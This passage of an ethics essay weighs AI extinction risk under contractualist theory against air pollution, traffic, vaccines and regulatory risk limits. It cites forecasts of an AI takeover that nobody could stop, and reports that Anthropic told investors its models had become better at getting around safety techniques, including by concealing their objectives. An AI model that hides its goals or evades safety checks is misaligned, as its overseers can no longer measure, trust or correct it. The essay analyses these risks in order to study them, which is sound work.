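The newest panel figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), for which experts estimated in May and June 2026 the chance of a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. A 10% chance of such a catastrophe gives the average person a risk of death between 1% and 10%,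 depending on how many people it kills.

The most alarming recent forecast comes from Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. In November 2026 he opened a series of lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", meaning that AI systems pursuing goals would be in charge and nobody could stop them. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. A few days later, he told Patel (2026) in the interview *Paul Christiano* that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and much higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover, but he did not give a probability that everyone would.

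These distinctions tend to disappear when others repeat the numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as giving a 10–25% chance of things going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for human civilisation as a whole. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, describes the same range as Amodei's probability that AI destroys humanity. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists prominent people's estimates, from 10% to 99.9%, and warns that these people do not all mean the same thing by "doom".

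This disagreement could decide between Lena and George, who is about 80 and may die waiting. Her complaint against launching now is stronger than his against a five-year wait only if waiting removes an extinction risk of more than about 8.7%. Hubinger's figure is above that and both tournament medians are below it. (None of them is an estimate of what a five-year wait would achieve, so the comparison is only rough.)

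### Whose belief

The simplest rule would use the developer's own estimate. Suppose two companies build identical systems. The head of one sincerely believes launching carries a 15% risk of extinction, and the head of the other sincerely believes the risk is 0.01%. Under this rule, the first company might wrong everyone by launching while the second wrongs nobody, although they do the same thing to the same people. The second head's sincerity may be an excuse, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to accept the risk.

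The rule also works badly when several companies compete. If five of them estimate the risk at 0.1%, 1%, 3%, 5% and 10%, the first to launch will probably be the one that estimated 0.1%. If the middle estimate of 3% is correct, everyone faces thirty times the risk that the company believed it was imposing.

We could instead use the beliefs of the people at risk. Someone who is 99.9% sure that AI will kill us would then have a complaint almost as strong as one against certain death, and a single such person could stop nearly any launch. This brings back the individual veto that Häggström wanted to avoid. It also leaves people who underestimate a danger with too little protection.

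A third option is to use the probability that the available evidence supports. Steuwer argues that contractualists need some standard of this kind. If an act were wrong only when it led to harm, we could not use the theory to decide what to do, since we have to choose before we know whether harm will follow.

The evidence standard is the most plausible of the three, but it has two difficulties. The tournament participants heard one another's arguments and still disagreed, so the evidence may support a range of probabilities rather than one. And much of the evidence about an AI system belongs to the company that built it. If the standard counted only the evidence a company already has, the company could keep its estimate low by not running tests. The standard should therefore include whatever the company could find out with reasonable effort.

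### Luckless and doomed victims

The last candidate is objective chance, which is a feature of the world rather than of anyone's beliefs. Before you toss a fair coin, its chance of landing heads is 50%. Once it has landed and you have covered it without looking, the chance that it landed heads is either 0% or 100%, though you should still be 50% confident that it did.

Philosophers call Frick's view epistemic because it uses confidence. He cares about the prospects of the people we can identify. If finding out who will die is impossible or too burdensome, we should treat the case as one in which many people each have a small complaint. Steuwer's objective view uses chance instead, which is why it treats Dust and Wheel differently. The victim of the dust has a full-strength complaint because they are already doomed, but the victim of the roulette wheel does not, because until the wheel spun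 it could have been anyone.

Steuwer defends the distinction by imagining the US president apologising for the deaths. The president could address Charlotte Williams of Santa Barbara by name or as "the Californian with the genetic predisposition". Either way the president is speaking to one existing person, and knowing her name adds nothing of moral importance. If the president apologised to whoever the wheel will hit, there would be no such person to address. Steuwer also draws on John Broome's view about fairness that people who lose a lottery have less to complain about than people who never had a chance of winning.

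The two views disagree about a variation on the wartime pilots story. Suppose the commanders draw lots in secret, load half the planes with extra bombs and too little fuel to return, and send all the pilots up without telling them which planes are which. As far as each pilot knows, his risk of death is 50%, compared with 75% on ordinary missions. Frick's view may therefore allow the plan. Steuwer's view forbids it because half the pilots are already certain to die when the planes take off.

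In another of Steuwer's cases, a doctor has to give two unconscious patients the same treatment. They have different diseases, but she doesn't know who has which. Whatever she does will help one at the other's expense, though their interests seem to coincide if she considers only each patient's even odds. Steuwer thinks she should take this conflict into account even though she doesn't know which patient she will help.

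An obvious objection is that if the laws of physics fix everything in advance, every victim is doomed. Steuwer replies that the relevant kind of chance is chance at the level of human choices. We can choose to toss a coin, but not to toss it with exactly the force that produces heads. Traffic deaths are therefore a matter of chance in this sense, while a fatal allergic reaction may not be.

### If the outcome is already settled

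Steuwer does not discuss AI, so applying the objective view to it requires some inference. A finished AI system may be more like the covered coin than the coin in the air. Its trained parameters are fixed, and whether it would turn on people given the opportunity may already be settled, much as the Californian's predisposition is. A 5% estimate of the risk of launching it would then mean a 5% probability that the launch dooms everyone and a 95% probability that it endangers no one. Nobody would face a 5% objective chance of death.

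This won't be true of every AI risk. Before training, the outcome may not yet be settled, because developers choose a training method but not the exact system it produces. Even after training, much may depend on what users and governments do.

When the outcome is already settled, the objective view seems at first to give no guidance. In Dust we know that someone is doomed but not who, whereas with the AI system we don't know whether anyone is doomed. If the possibility of being doomed gave people a full-strength complaint, even a one-in-a-trillion suspicion that the system is deadly would be enough to forbid the launch.

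Steuwer comes closest to this problem when discussing vaccines. A vaccine might kill people through random mutations, which would make the victims luckless, or through a genetic predisposition, which would make them doomed. We often can't be sure which, but we usually have some evidence, and Steuwer says this evidence should influence what we do. Since Steuwer also wants rightness to depend on evidence, the natural extension is to discount each person's complaint by the probability that they are doomed, though Steuwer doesn't state this rule. The rule would make each complaint 5% as strong as a complaint against certain death, the same result as on Frick's view.

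The two views can agree here because a system that would kill everyone is bad for all of us. In the doctor's case, the treatment is good for one patient and bad for the other, and ignorance hides this conflict of interests.

It still matters whether the outcome is already settled. If the system is dangerous, its developers can't truthfully say that the people it kills had a 95% chance of surviving the launch. More importantly, testing might reveal the danger before anyone dies, whereas inspecting a fair roulette wheel can't reveal where the ball will land. Frick's view also gives developers a reason to test, since it lets them rely on people's ignorance of their fates only when finding out would be impossible or too burdensome.

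Suppose a system has a 5% probability of killing everyone if launched, and a six-month test would catch 80% of dangerous systems without failing any safe ones. The company will abandon the system if it fails the test. On the earlier assumptions about their lifespans, running the test adds about 2.4 years to Lena's life expectancy compared with launching now, but shortens George's by about 10 months because he might die during the six months. Her complaint against skipping the test is therefore almost three times as strong as his against running it. On these assumptions, the test is worth running if it catches more than about a third of dangerous systems.

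However, tests may be getting less reliable. According to Nolan, Anthropic told prospective investors in October 2026 that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

### The burden of proof

Suppose one principle lets developers launch whenever their own estimate of the risk is low enough, while another requires them to show independent assessors that it is. Lena could reasonably reject the first because it exposes her to the mistakes of whichever developer is most optimistic, and to those of developers who avoid learning about their own systems. Sharing evidence is a much smaller burden on a developer than this exposure is on her.

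Developers also can't easily dismiss the danger as fanciful. Anthropic warns in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company preparing to sell shares has legal reasons to mention even remote risks, so the warning is only weak evidence of how likely they are. But it shows that the company considers the possibility serious enough to disclose to investors, and it would be odd for the company to tell everyone else that they need no evidence.

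George could reasonably reject a principle that required developers to prove their systems completely safe, because nobody can prove that about a new technology and he would probably die before anyone did. The usual argument for putting the burden of proof on whoever creates a risk assumes that doing nothing is harmless, which isn't true for him. Contractualists can therefore require developers to produce evidence without concluding that any remaining doubt should stop a launch.

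Independent assessors will often disagree too, and someone has to combine their estimates. Using the highest would give the most pessimistic assessor a veto, and using the lowest would repeat the problem with the optimistic developer. The choice between the median and the mean can also change whose complaint is stronger. Lena's and George's complaints are equal at 8.7%, which lies between the 2023 survey's median of 5% and its mean of 16.2%.

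The mean is a better choice if we can't tell which assessors are right. If half of them say 10% and half say zero, someone who trusts both halves equally should act on 5%. Confident sceptics therefore can't lower the estimate much. To put the risk below 0.1%, you would have to be more than 99% sure that the people who say 10% are wrong. But a few people who say 99% can raise the mean a lot, so assessors would need to give reasons for their numbers.

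### Attitudes to risk

People who agree about the probability may still disagree about whether to take the gamble. The philosopher Lara Buchak holds that it can be rational to weight bad outcomes more heavily than their probabilities. In Bostrom's model, caution comes instead from valuing each extra year of life less than the one before. On Buchak's view, you could value every year equally and still rationally refuse a gamble that would raise your life expectancy.

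Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, describes Buchak's view of how we should make risky choices for other people. We should use the person's own attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable, so that they cannot reasonably reject our choice as too risky. Suppose an acquaintance has either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful, while ice would leave some pain in either case. Buchak thinks we should use ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely.

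For a gamble between immediate death and *T* years of life, the formula reduces to

*value of the gamble = r(probability of surviving) × T*

where *r* is a function that represents the person's caution. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the value is simply life expectancy. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², a 50% chance of surviving counts as only 25%. Buchak suggests that counting it as about 17% is close to the limit of what is reasonable.

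The table applies this to a launch that adds 20 years of life if it succeeds. The years left without AI count as certain. The last column uses the curve *r*(*p*) = *p*^2.58, which matches Buchak's limit.

| Years left without AI | Acceptable extinction risk with no extra caution | With *r*(*p*) = *p*² | Near the limit of reasonable caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 25% | 13% | 11% |
| 40 | 33% | 18% | 15% |
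| 8 | 71% | 47% | 38% |

Caution matters, but disagreement about the probabilities usually matters more. Near the limit, caution makes a 1% risk of extinction count as if it were about 2.6%, whereas the estimates of the median expert and the median superforecaster in the tournament differed by a factor of eight.

Mogensen finds a problem with extending Buchak's rule to groups. Suppose Afryea and Beom-seok can each have a wellbeing of 5 for certain, or we can toss a coin that gives one of them 11 and the other nothing. The toss would certainly raise their total from 10 to 11. But if both have the attitude *r*(*p*) = *p*², the toss is worth only 2.75 to each of them, so both would prefer the certain 5. Mogensen thinks there is good reason to say that respecting people's attitudes requires us to assess each person's prospects separately, which consequentialists cannot do if they care only about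 how good the outcomes are. Contractualists already assess prospects this way. Mogensen also argues that the approach may fail when our choices affect who will exist, but this would not affect the complaints of people who are already alive.

Buchak's default does not necessarily favour Lena, though, because waiting five years is a gamble for George too. He would have a 46% chance of dying before the launch, and if he is cautious, he would give that possibility extra weight.

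## Air pollution, vaccination and traffic as comparisons

Whichever estimate of extinction risk we accept, we still need to compare it with the risks contractualists already permit. Air pollution is more dangerous to the average person than a 1% risk of extinction spread over 25 years. So, at least for air pollution, it is wrong to assume, as people usually do, that everyday activities put each person in very little danger while a serious chance of extinction puts everyone in a lot.

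### The annual risks

Air pollution caused an estimated 7.9 million deaths in 2023, with an uncertainty range of 6.4 to 9.4 million, according to the Health Effects Institute's *State of Global Air 2025* (2025). In a population of 8.1 billion, that is about 98 deaths per 100,000 people, or nearly 1 in 1,000. The World Health Organization (WHO) gives a lower figure of 6.6 million for 2021, or about 84 per 100,000. Even at 6.4 million deaths, the rate would be almost twice the annual rate for a 1% extinction risk.

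Road traffic kills fewer people than air pollution. WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026) puts road deaths at 1.16 million in 2025, or about 1 in 7,000 people.

Vaccines are far safer than air pollution or traffic. In May 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration restricted Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine because it could cause thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome, a rare clotting disorder. The agency had confirmed nine deaths, or 0.48 per million doses.

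| Source of risk | Deaths per 100,000 people per year | Risk over 25 years | Average loss per person from one year's exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction at 10% | 421 | 10% | 61 days |
| Air pollution | 98 | 2.4% | 10 days |
| AI extinction at 1% | 40 | 1% | 6 days |
| Road traffic | 14 | 0.35% | 2 days |
| AI extinction at 0.1% | 4 | 0.1% | 14 hours |
| Fatal clotting, one dose only | 0.05 | 0.00005% | 10 minutes |

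The last column is based on an assumed 40 years of life lost per death, except for air pollution, where it is based on an estimate of healthy years lost.

Everyday risks look tiny partly because we measure them over short periods. Steuwer's one in forty million may be about right for crossing a road once, but people cross roads all their lives. At the current rate, someone who lives for 73 years has about a 1% chance of dying in traffic. The lifetime risk from air pollution is much higher. About 61 million people died of all causes in 2023, according to WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026), so polluted air accounts for roughly one death in eight. If that share stayed the same, the average person's lifetime risk would be around 13%, which is above even the highest reference probability for AI.

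### Age at death

Nearly 5 million of the 7.9 million people killed by air pollution were over 70, and the Health Effects Institute counts another 676,000 who were under five. That leaves about 2.3 million deaths among the roughly 6.9 billion people between those ages, or 33 per 100,000. For them, air pollution is on average slightly less dangerous than a 1% extinction risk. For people over 70, it carries about a 1% risk of death every year.

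We can also count lost years instead of deaths. The Health Effects Institute estimates that people lost 232 million healthy years of life to air pollution in 2023, or about 10 days per person. Someone with 40 years left loses about 6 days in expectation from one year's share of a 1% extinction risk. Air pollution is still worse, but by a factor of less than two, compared with 2.4 when we count deaths. The 10 days also include time lived in poor health, so the gap would be smaller if we counted only years lost to death.

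Road deaths come much earlier in life. Traffic is the leading cause of death for people aged 5 to 29, and two-thirds of those killed are between 18 and 59, according to WHO's *Road traffic injuries*. The 40-year assumption is probably roughly right, so after adjusting for age, the risk from traffic is still about a third as large as a 1% extinction risk.

World averages also leave out large differences between places. After adjustment for age, air pollution kills 195 people per 100,000 each year in South Asia and 16.7 in high-income countries. (Without the adjustment, the high-income figure is about 41, because rich countries have more old people.) For Lena, who is 20, a 1% extinction risk would be a greater threat than air pollution if she lived in Finland, but the two risks would be much closer in size if she lived in Bangladesh.

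### One factory and one driver

These figures cover whole practices, and a single factory or driver adds far less risk. The air pollution total includes deaths from cooking smoke, desert dust and wildfires as well as industry. Fossil fuels account for 1.34 million of the deaths, which is about 17 per 100,000 people per year, or 0.4% over 25 years.

If a large power station causes 200 deaths a year in a region of 100 million people, each resident's annual risk from it is one in 500,000. If the world has two billion motor vehicles, they cause about one death a year for every 1,700 vehicles. An average driver whose risk to others is spread across a city of a million people then adds about one in 1.7 billion to each person's annual risk of death. A company that launches an AI system with a 1% chance of causing extinction imposes about 17 million times as much risk on each person in a single launch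 as that driver does in a year.

That is an enormous difference, but it doesn't settle the matter. Scanlon's theory tests principles for everyone's behaviour, and a principle that allows one person to drive allows everybody else to drive too. People have to live with the risk from all the traffic that results. We therefore can't justify driving just by pointing out how little each driver adds. (AI developers who each add a small part of the total risk could otherwise say the same.)

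The strength of a complaint also depends on the alternative, and no available alternative eliminates air pollution. An Indian programme helps poor households switch from wood and dung to bottled gas, and modelling cited by the Health Effects Institute suggests that more than 150,000 lives a year would be saved if all these households cooked only with gas. This is about 10 deaths per 100,000 Indians, so the average Indian's complaint against doing without this measure is about a tenth as strong as the worldwide death rate from air pollution might suggest. By contrast, a company that cancels a dangerous launch removes the whole risk of that launch, though some of the risk returns if a competitor is likely to launch a similar system instead.

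### What people get in return

If the lifetime risk of dying on the road is about 1%, it is too large to dismiss as trivial, and we can defend driving only by showing that people get enough in return. The UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026) gives a rate of 8 road deaths per 100,000 people in high-income countries in 2021. At $10 million per life, avoiding that risk is worth $800 a year to each person. Most people in those countries would lose far more than $800 a year if motor vehicles disappeared, because even people who never drive rely on vehicles for food deliveries and ambulances.

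This is an argument against banning cars, but it does not excuse every death they cause. Endörfer quotes the philosopher Yunmeng Cai's view that people can reasonably reject a risk if they could get a similar benefit at lower risk. According to WHO, ten countries halved their road deaths in the decade to 2021. If another country could have done the same at modest cost and didn't, people at risk on its roads may have a strong complaint about how the government regulates driving, even if they have none about driving itself.

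The Johnson & Johnson vaccine illustrates Cai's point. Between 2020 and 2023, 22.1 million more people died worldwide than expected, or about one in every 360. A one-in-two-million chance of fatal clotting is negligible by comparison, and for most people the vaccine would have been well worth taking if no other had existed. But other vaccines gave similar protection without this side effect, so the agency limited the vaccine mainly to people who couldn't or wouldn't take the alternatives. At $10 million per life, avoiding the clotting risk was worth less than $5 per dose.

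So a small extinction risk can also be unreasonable if people could get similar benefits from AI more safely. Lena often could, but George could less often because he may not live to see the safer system.

Cai's principle also makes air pollution a poor precedent for permitting AI risk. Every dollar spent on pollution controls in the United States has yielded roughly $30 in benefits, and the Health Effects Institute cites estimates for Delhi of benefits 2 to 3.6 times the costs. Contractualists can't use these totals directly, but they suggest that many people are exposed to serious risks that others could remove quite cheaply. Anyone who argues that a 1% extinction risk must be acceptable because we tolerate a greater risk from dirty air is assuming that we are right to tolerate the risk from dirty air.

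### Who benefits and who can refuse

Vaccines suit Frick's argument well because the person who takes the risk also gets the protection and can usually refuse both, which is true of few other risks.

More than half of the people killed on the roads were walking, cycling or riding a motorcycle. Nine in ten deaths occur in low- and middle-income countries, which have only around 60% of the vehicles. Men are about three times as likely as women to die on the road. A pedestrian who can't afford a car gets something from traffic, such as cheaper goods in the shops, but has a weaker reason to accept it than the driver who might hit her. She can avoid some roads but hardly all of them.

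Air pollution is even harder to avoid. Rich people can buy filters or move away, but poor people mostly can't. Smoke from household fuels kills about 2.8 million people a year. The people at risk from this smoke do benefit from the fire, since they eat the food cooked over it. But many of the 2.6 billion people who cook this way have no affordable alternative, so it would be odd to say they chose the risk.

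Nobody can opt out of the risk from air pollution or AI extinction, but the two risks are distributed differently. South Asians are far more likely to die from polluted air than people in rich countries, whereas extinction would threaten everyone equally. This removes one kind of unfairness, but the benefits of AI may still be very unequal. A Bangladeshi farmer who has little chance of getting the new medicines can complain that he would bear the same risk as the shareholders of the company that built the system, for a much smaller share of the benefits.

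### Compensation

Another way to make a risk acceptable is to promise to look after anyone it harms. The philosopher Rahul Kumar defends air travel provided that airlines take due care and people injured by falling debris can claim compensation. Endörfer agrees that victims should be compensated, but argues that ex ante contractualists can't explain why.

Suppose Jeb, the farmer under the flight path, has a one-in-a-million chance of losing an arm, and $500,000 would fully make up for it. The airlines could promise him $500,000 if he is injured, or give him 50 cents now and nothing later. In advance, both offers are worth 50 cents to him, so he has no complaint against either, and if the airlines raised the cash payment to a dollar, he ought to prefer it. But if he got the dollar and debris then took off his arm, we would have to tell him that he had already been compensated, which Endörfer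 calls callous.

Ex ante contractualists might answer that we have a separate duty to help injured people. Endörfer thinks this leads to a dilemma. If the duty covers only emergency care, it still leaves Jeb much worse off than he needs to be. If it is generous enough to make up for his injury, ex post contractualists can rely on it too. They would then have no reason to ban air travel, and the ex ante view would lose its main advantage.

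A better answer may be that people are cautious. Most of us would rather have insurance against losing an arm than its expected value in cash, which is why insurance companies can make a profit. Endörfer accepts this but says that a large enough payment, perhaps $10,000, would still persuade Jeb to give up the insurance. With ten million people under the flight paths, that would cost $100 billion, while compensating the ten people injured would cost $5 million. Endörfer replies that contractualists are not allowed to add up the costs to different payers, and that each payer's share could be small. Even so, Jeb's preference for cash would depend on an offer that nobody has much reason to make.

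If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation, so due care is the only one of Kumar's two conditions that could still be met. A person killed by a car or polluted air can't be compensated either, and Endörfer counts death among the harms that compensation can't make good. But a driver's insurer can at least support the victim's children.

It is difficult to tell whose deaths air pollution caused. About 86% of the deaths are from noncommunicable diseases such as heart disease and stroke. Researchers can estimate that air pollution causes a quarter of deaths from heart disease, but they can't tell which deaths those are, so a government that wanted to compensate the victims' families would not know whom to pay.

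People could still be paid in advance for bearing a risk of extinction. Jones's method values a 1% risk at $100,000 per person, so paying everyone would cost $820 trillion, or about seven years of global economic output. This is too high because poorer people would accept less, but the true figure would still be vast. For a one-in-a-million risk, the payment would be only $10 each. The callousness objection has much less force for extinction, since no injured Jeb would be left asking for help that others could easily give.

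The most realistic form of compensation is the one Bostrom describes, in which AI gives people much longer lives. Unlike insurance, which pays people when things go badly, the extra years would go only to people who had survived the launch. On the ex ante view, this difference doesn't matter as long as the expected gain is large enough, though cautious people may think it matters a great deal.

Even full compensation would not always justify imposing a risk. Endörfer imagines a rule that lets people point a six-chamber revolver loaded with five bullets at a stranger's legs and pull the trigger, as long as they pay for any injury. Both ex ante and ex post contractualists can reject this rule because of how it treats the stranger. Some people may feel the same about a company that risks everyone's lives without asking them.

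### The prevention paradox

Air pollution also shows why it can be hard to get people to care about a risk that kills millions. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out that more deaths can occur among many people at low risk than among a few at high risk. This leads to what is known as the prevention paradox, in which a measure that protects the whole population may save many lives while doing very little for each person.

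The Health Effects Institute notes that smoking and a lack of education probably affect an individual's risk of neurodegenerative disease more than air pollution does. But so many people breathe polluted air that it accounts for an estimated 626,000 dementia deaths a year, with a range of 75,000 to 1.8 million.

Suppose a health service can afford one of two programmes. The first would reduce the risk of death from 20% to 10% for 1,000 people with a dangerous heart condition, saving 100 lives on average. The second would reduce it from 0.01% to 0.005% for ten million people, saving 500 on average. Ex ante contractualists choose the first, because each heart patient gains 2,000 times as much as anyone gains from the second. As John argues, the theory's fit with our intuitions in such cases doesn't depend on how we interpret probability, so we need not settle the dispute between Frick and Steuwer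 first. John also doubts that the theory can provide a complete ethics of risk.

Air pollution seems to be one of the harder cases for ex ante contractualism. If the world cut deaths from air pollution by a tenth, about 790,000 fewer people would die each year, but the average person's annual risk would fall by only 1 in 10,000. Because ex ante contractualism compares people one at a time, it implies that we would have to cure a single dying patient first if we could not do both. Many people will think 790,000 lives a year is too many to give up for this reason.

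Extinction fits Rose's pattern only when the risk, or our ability to reduce it, is small. Halving a 0.1% risk raises each person's chance of survival by 1 in 2,000, far less than the heart patients would gain. Halving a 10% risk raises it by 5 percentage points, half of what the heart patients would gain and 1,000 times what each person would get from the second programme. At that level everyone is at high risk, so protecting the greatest number and protecting those most at risk are no longer such different aims.

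### What remains of the contrast

AI poses a greater risk to each person than everyday dangers do only if the probability of extinction is high enough. At 10% over 25 years, AI is more than four times as dangerous as air pollution. At 1%, it is less dangerous than air pollution for the average person worldwide, but more dangerous for most young people in rich countries. At 0.1%, road traffic is more than three times as dangerous as AI. Someone who thinks the risk is 0.1% therefore can't argue that AI development must stop because it endangers each of us more than ordinary life does.

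AI differs from traffic and air pollution in two ways, whatever the probability of extinction. First, a single company can impose the whole risk of an AI launch, whereas nobody controls more than a small part of the world's traffic or air pollution. Second, societies survive road accidents and air pollution and can learn from them. The global rate of road deaths fell by 21% between 2011 and 2025, and the age-adjusted death rate from air pollution also fell by 21% between 2013 and 2023. A principle that permits driving can therefore require people to keep making it safer as evidence comes in, which gives each person better prospects than today's death rate implies.

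American regulators restricted the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after nine deaths in almost 19 million doses. AI developers can also learn from small accidents, if any happen and if they resemble the kind that could cause extinction. But they can't learn from extinction itself, so all of the due care for a system that might kill everyone has to come before launch.

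## Risk thresholds used by regulators and AI extinction estimates

Regulators of other dangerous industries also have to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and some have set numerical limits. The best-known British limit covers the danger to any one person, and an extinction risk of 1% over 25 years is about four times that limit. Another British rule also takes account of how many people would die. If that rule is stretched far beyond its intended use, the same extinction risk is more than 300 million times too high.

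### Limits on one person's risk

The best-known limits come from the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace and industrial safety. Its *Reducing risks, protecting people* sorts activities into three bands by the annual risk of death they impose on an individual. Above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, or 1 in 1,000 for workers, a risk is unacceptable whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons for keeping the activity. Below 1 in a million, it is "broadly acceptable". In between, people may have to tolerate the risk for the activity's benefits, provided that whoever creates the risk keeps it as low as reasonably practicable.

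| Extinction risk over 25 years | Annual risk | Compared with the 1 in 10,000 limit | Compared with 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 4 in 100,000 | less than half | 40 times |
| 1% | about 4 in 10,000 | 4 times | 400 times |
| 10% | about 4 in 1,000 | 42 times | 4,200 times |

The upper limit is about 0.25% over 25 years. A 0.1% risk is therefore in the tolerable band, but developers would still have to take every reasonably practicable precaution for it to be acceptable. A 10% risk is four times even the higher limit for workers.

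HSE first published this framework in 1988 for nuclear power, on the recommendation of Sir Frank Layfield, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still describes the tolerability of risk as central to its approach. HSE admits that the upper limits "rarely bite", because they were designed for the activities that are hardest to control and most industries do much better. In 1999–2000, for example, about one in 13,000 British workers in farming, forestry and related industries died at work. A 1% extinction risk over 25 years would give everyone an annual risk of death about five times as high.

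HSE is stricter about new developments. It advises against most new housing near a chemical plant if residents would face an annual risk of death above 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the general limit for the public, because refusing permission for new houses costs little compared with making an existing neighbourhood safer. Contractualists can accept this reasoning, because the strength of a complaint depends on the alternative. If this stricter limit also applied to AI systems that don't yet exist, a 0.1% extinction risk would be four times too high. But a would-be resident can usually live somewhere else, whereas George, who is about 80, may have no other way to get the treatments he would miss if an AI system were delayed.

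### What the numbers count

The US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) rules for cleaning up hazardous waste sites generally accept an added lifetime cancer risk of between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. The upper figure matches the British upper limit, but the British limit is for a single year. Spread over 70 years, the EPA's upper figure is 1 in 700,000 a year, which is close to what Britain considers broadly acceptable. An extinction risk of 0.1% over 25 years is about 4 in 100,000 a year, or 28 times that annual figure.

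That comparison isn't exact either, because not everyone who gets cancer dies of it. The Open University also explains that a one-in-a-million estimate of this kind is an upper bound, and the true risk may be much lower or zero. The reference probabilities for AI, by contrast, are sample values for the risk itself. If regulators used the most pessimistic credible estimate for AI, as they do for chemicals, far more AI projects would fail the test.

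Aviation's standard looks much stricter, but it is set per flight-hour. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. Someone who flies 100 hours a year then faces an annual risk of one in 10 million from such failures. But an AI system might run day and night. If it had a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone in each hour of operation, the risk would be about 1 in 114,000 a year, or 0.02% over 25 years. The annual risk is well inside the British tolerable band, though it amounts to 72,000 expected deaths a year.

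The same paper gives the British nuclear limits as risks per plant per year, whereas HSE defines its limits as risks to an individual. If each plant could impose a 1 in 10,000 risk, someone living near ten plants could face ten times the individual limit.

### When many people would die at once

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces the distinction between individual and societal risk to Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis. Individual risk is one person's annual probability of death, and societal risk concerns the probability of an event that kills many people. Starr noticed that concerns about the two often conflict.

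Regulators often study societal risk with an FN curve, which plots the frequency of accidents that kill at least *N* people against *N*. They can then set a limit on frequency that falls as the number of deaths rises. HSE proposes one fixed point, at which the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. This figure comes from a study of the industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames. After some improvements there, ministers judged the risk to people living nearby just tolerable.

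The simplest way to extend this rule is to make the permitted frequency fall in proportion to the number of deaths:

*permitted annual frequency = (1 ÷ 5,000) × (50 ÷ number of deaths)*

For 8.2 billion deaths, this gives about 1 in 820 billion a year. The next table compares this with the individual limit for a hazard that would kill either everyone in a group or no one.

| People who would die together | Individual limit | Societal limit, extended in proportion |
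|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 8.2 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 820 billion |

There are good reasons to distrust the bottom row. HSE says its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit even burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums. Human extinction would kill 164 million times as many people as the accident the rule describes. The result also depends on how we extend the rule. If the permitted frequency fell with the square of the number of deaths, the limit for extinction would be about one in 130 quintillion a year.

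Nobody could show that an AI system met either limit. A safety argument that puts the risk at one in a trillion is useful only if the argument is almost certainly correct, because a one-in-a-million chance that the experts have made a serious mistake would matter far more than the risk they calculated.

Even if the extension were sound, an ex ante contractualist would have no reason to accept it. The proportional rule adds up deaths across people, because it limits each site to an average of 0.01 deaths a year from such accidents. On the ex ante view, your complaint doesn't depend on how many people would die with you. An ex post view that discounts for probability makes correlated deaths easier to justify.

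HSE has other reasons for concern about large accidents, including how the public and politicians would react. It notes that people may give extra weight to the death of a child, to dreaded diseases such as cancer, and to irreversible effects on future generations. Contractualists can consider a person's dread because it burdens that person, but they can count harm to future generations only if it burdens some individual.

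### Limits proposed for extinction itself

The most famous numerical limit on an extinction risk dates from the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb. In 1942, physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere or the oceans and destroy all life. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have stopped the work if the probability had been above about three in a million. The calculated figure was slightly lower, so the work continued, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

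It isn't clear that anyone made the decision this way. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, wrote in the 1970s that there had never been a probability of just under three in a million, because ignition was "simply impossible". The figure also varies between accounts. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives it as one in three million, and the historian James Hershberg says three in ten million in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties*.

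A 1946 technical report by three of the project's scientists found a self-sustaining reaction unlikely at any temperature. But as Häggström points out, it ended by calling further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. If Bethe was right, the true chance was always zero, and any probability described only the physicists' uncertainty. They were in the same position as a developer that doesn't know whether its finished AI system is dangerous, though the answer is already fixed.

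For a person with 40 years left to live, a three-in-a-million risk means an expected loss of about an hour. Whether it was reasonable to ask people to accept this depends on what they stood to gain. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* explains that Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer continued because they feared German scientists would build a bomb first. Preventing that was probably worth much more than an hour of life to most people. But Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test, Trinity, so the same risk would have needed a different justification.

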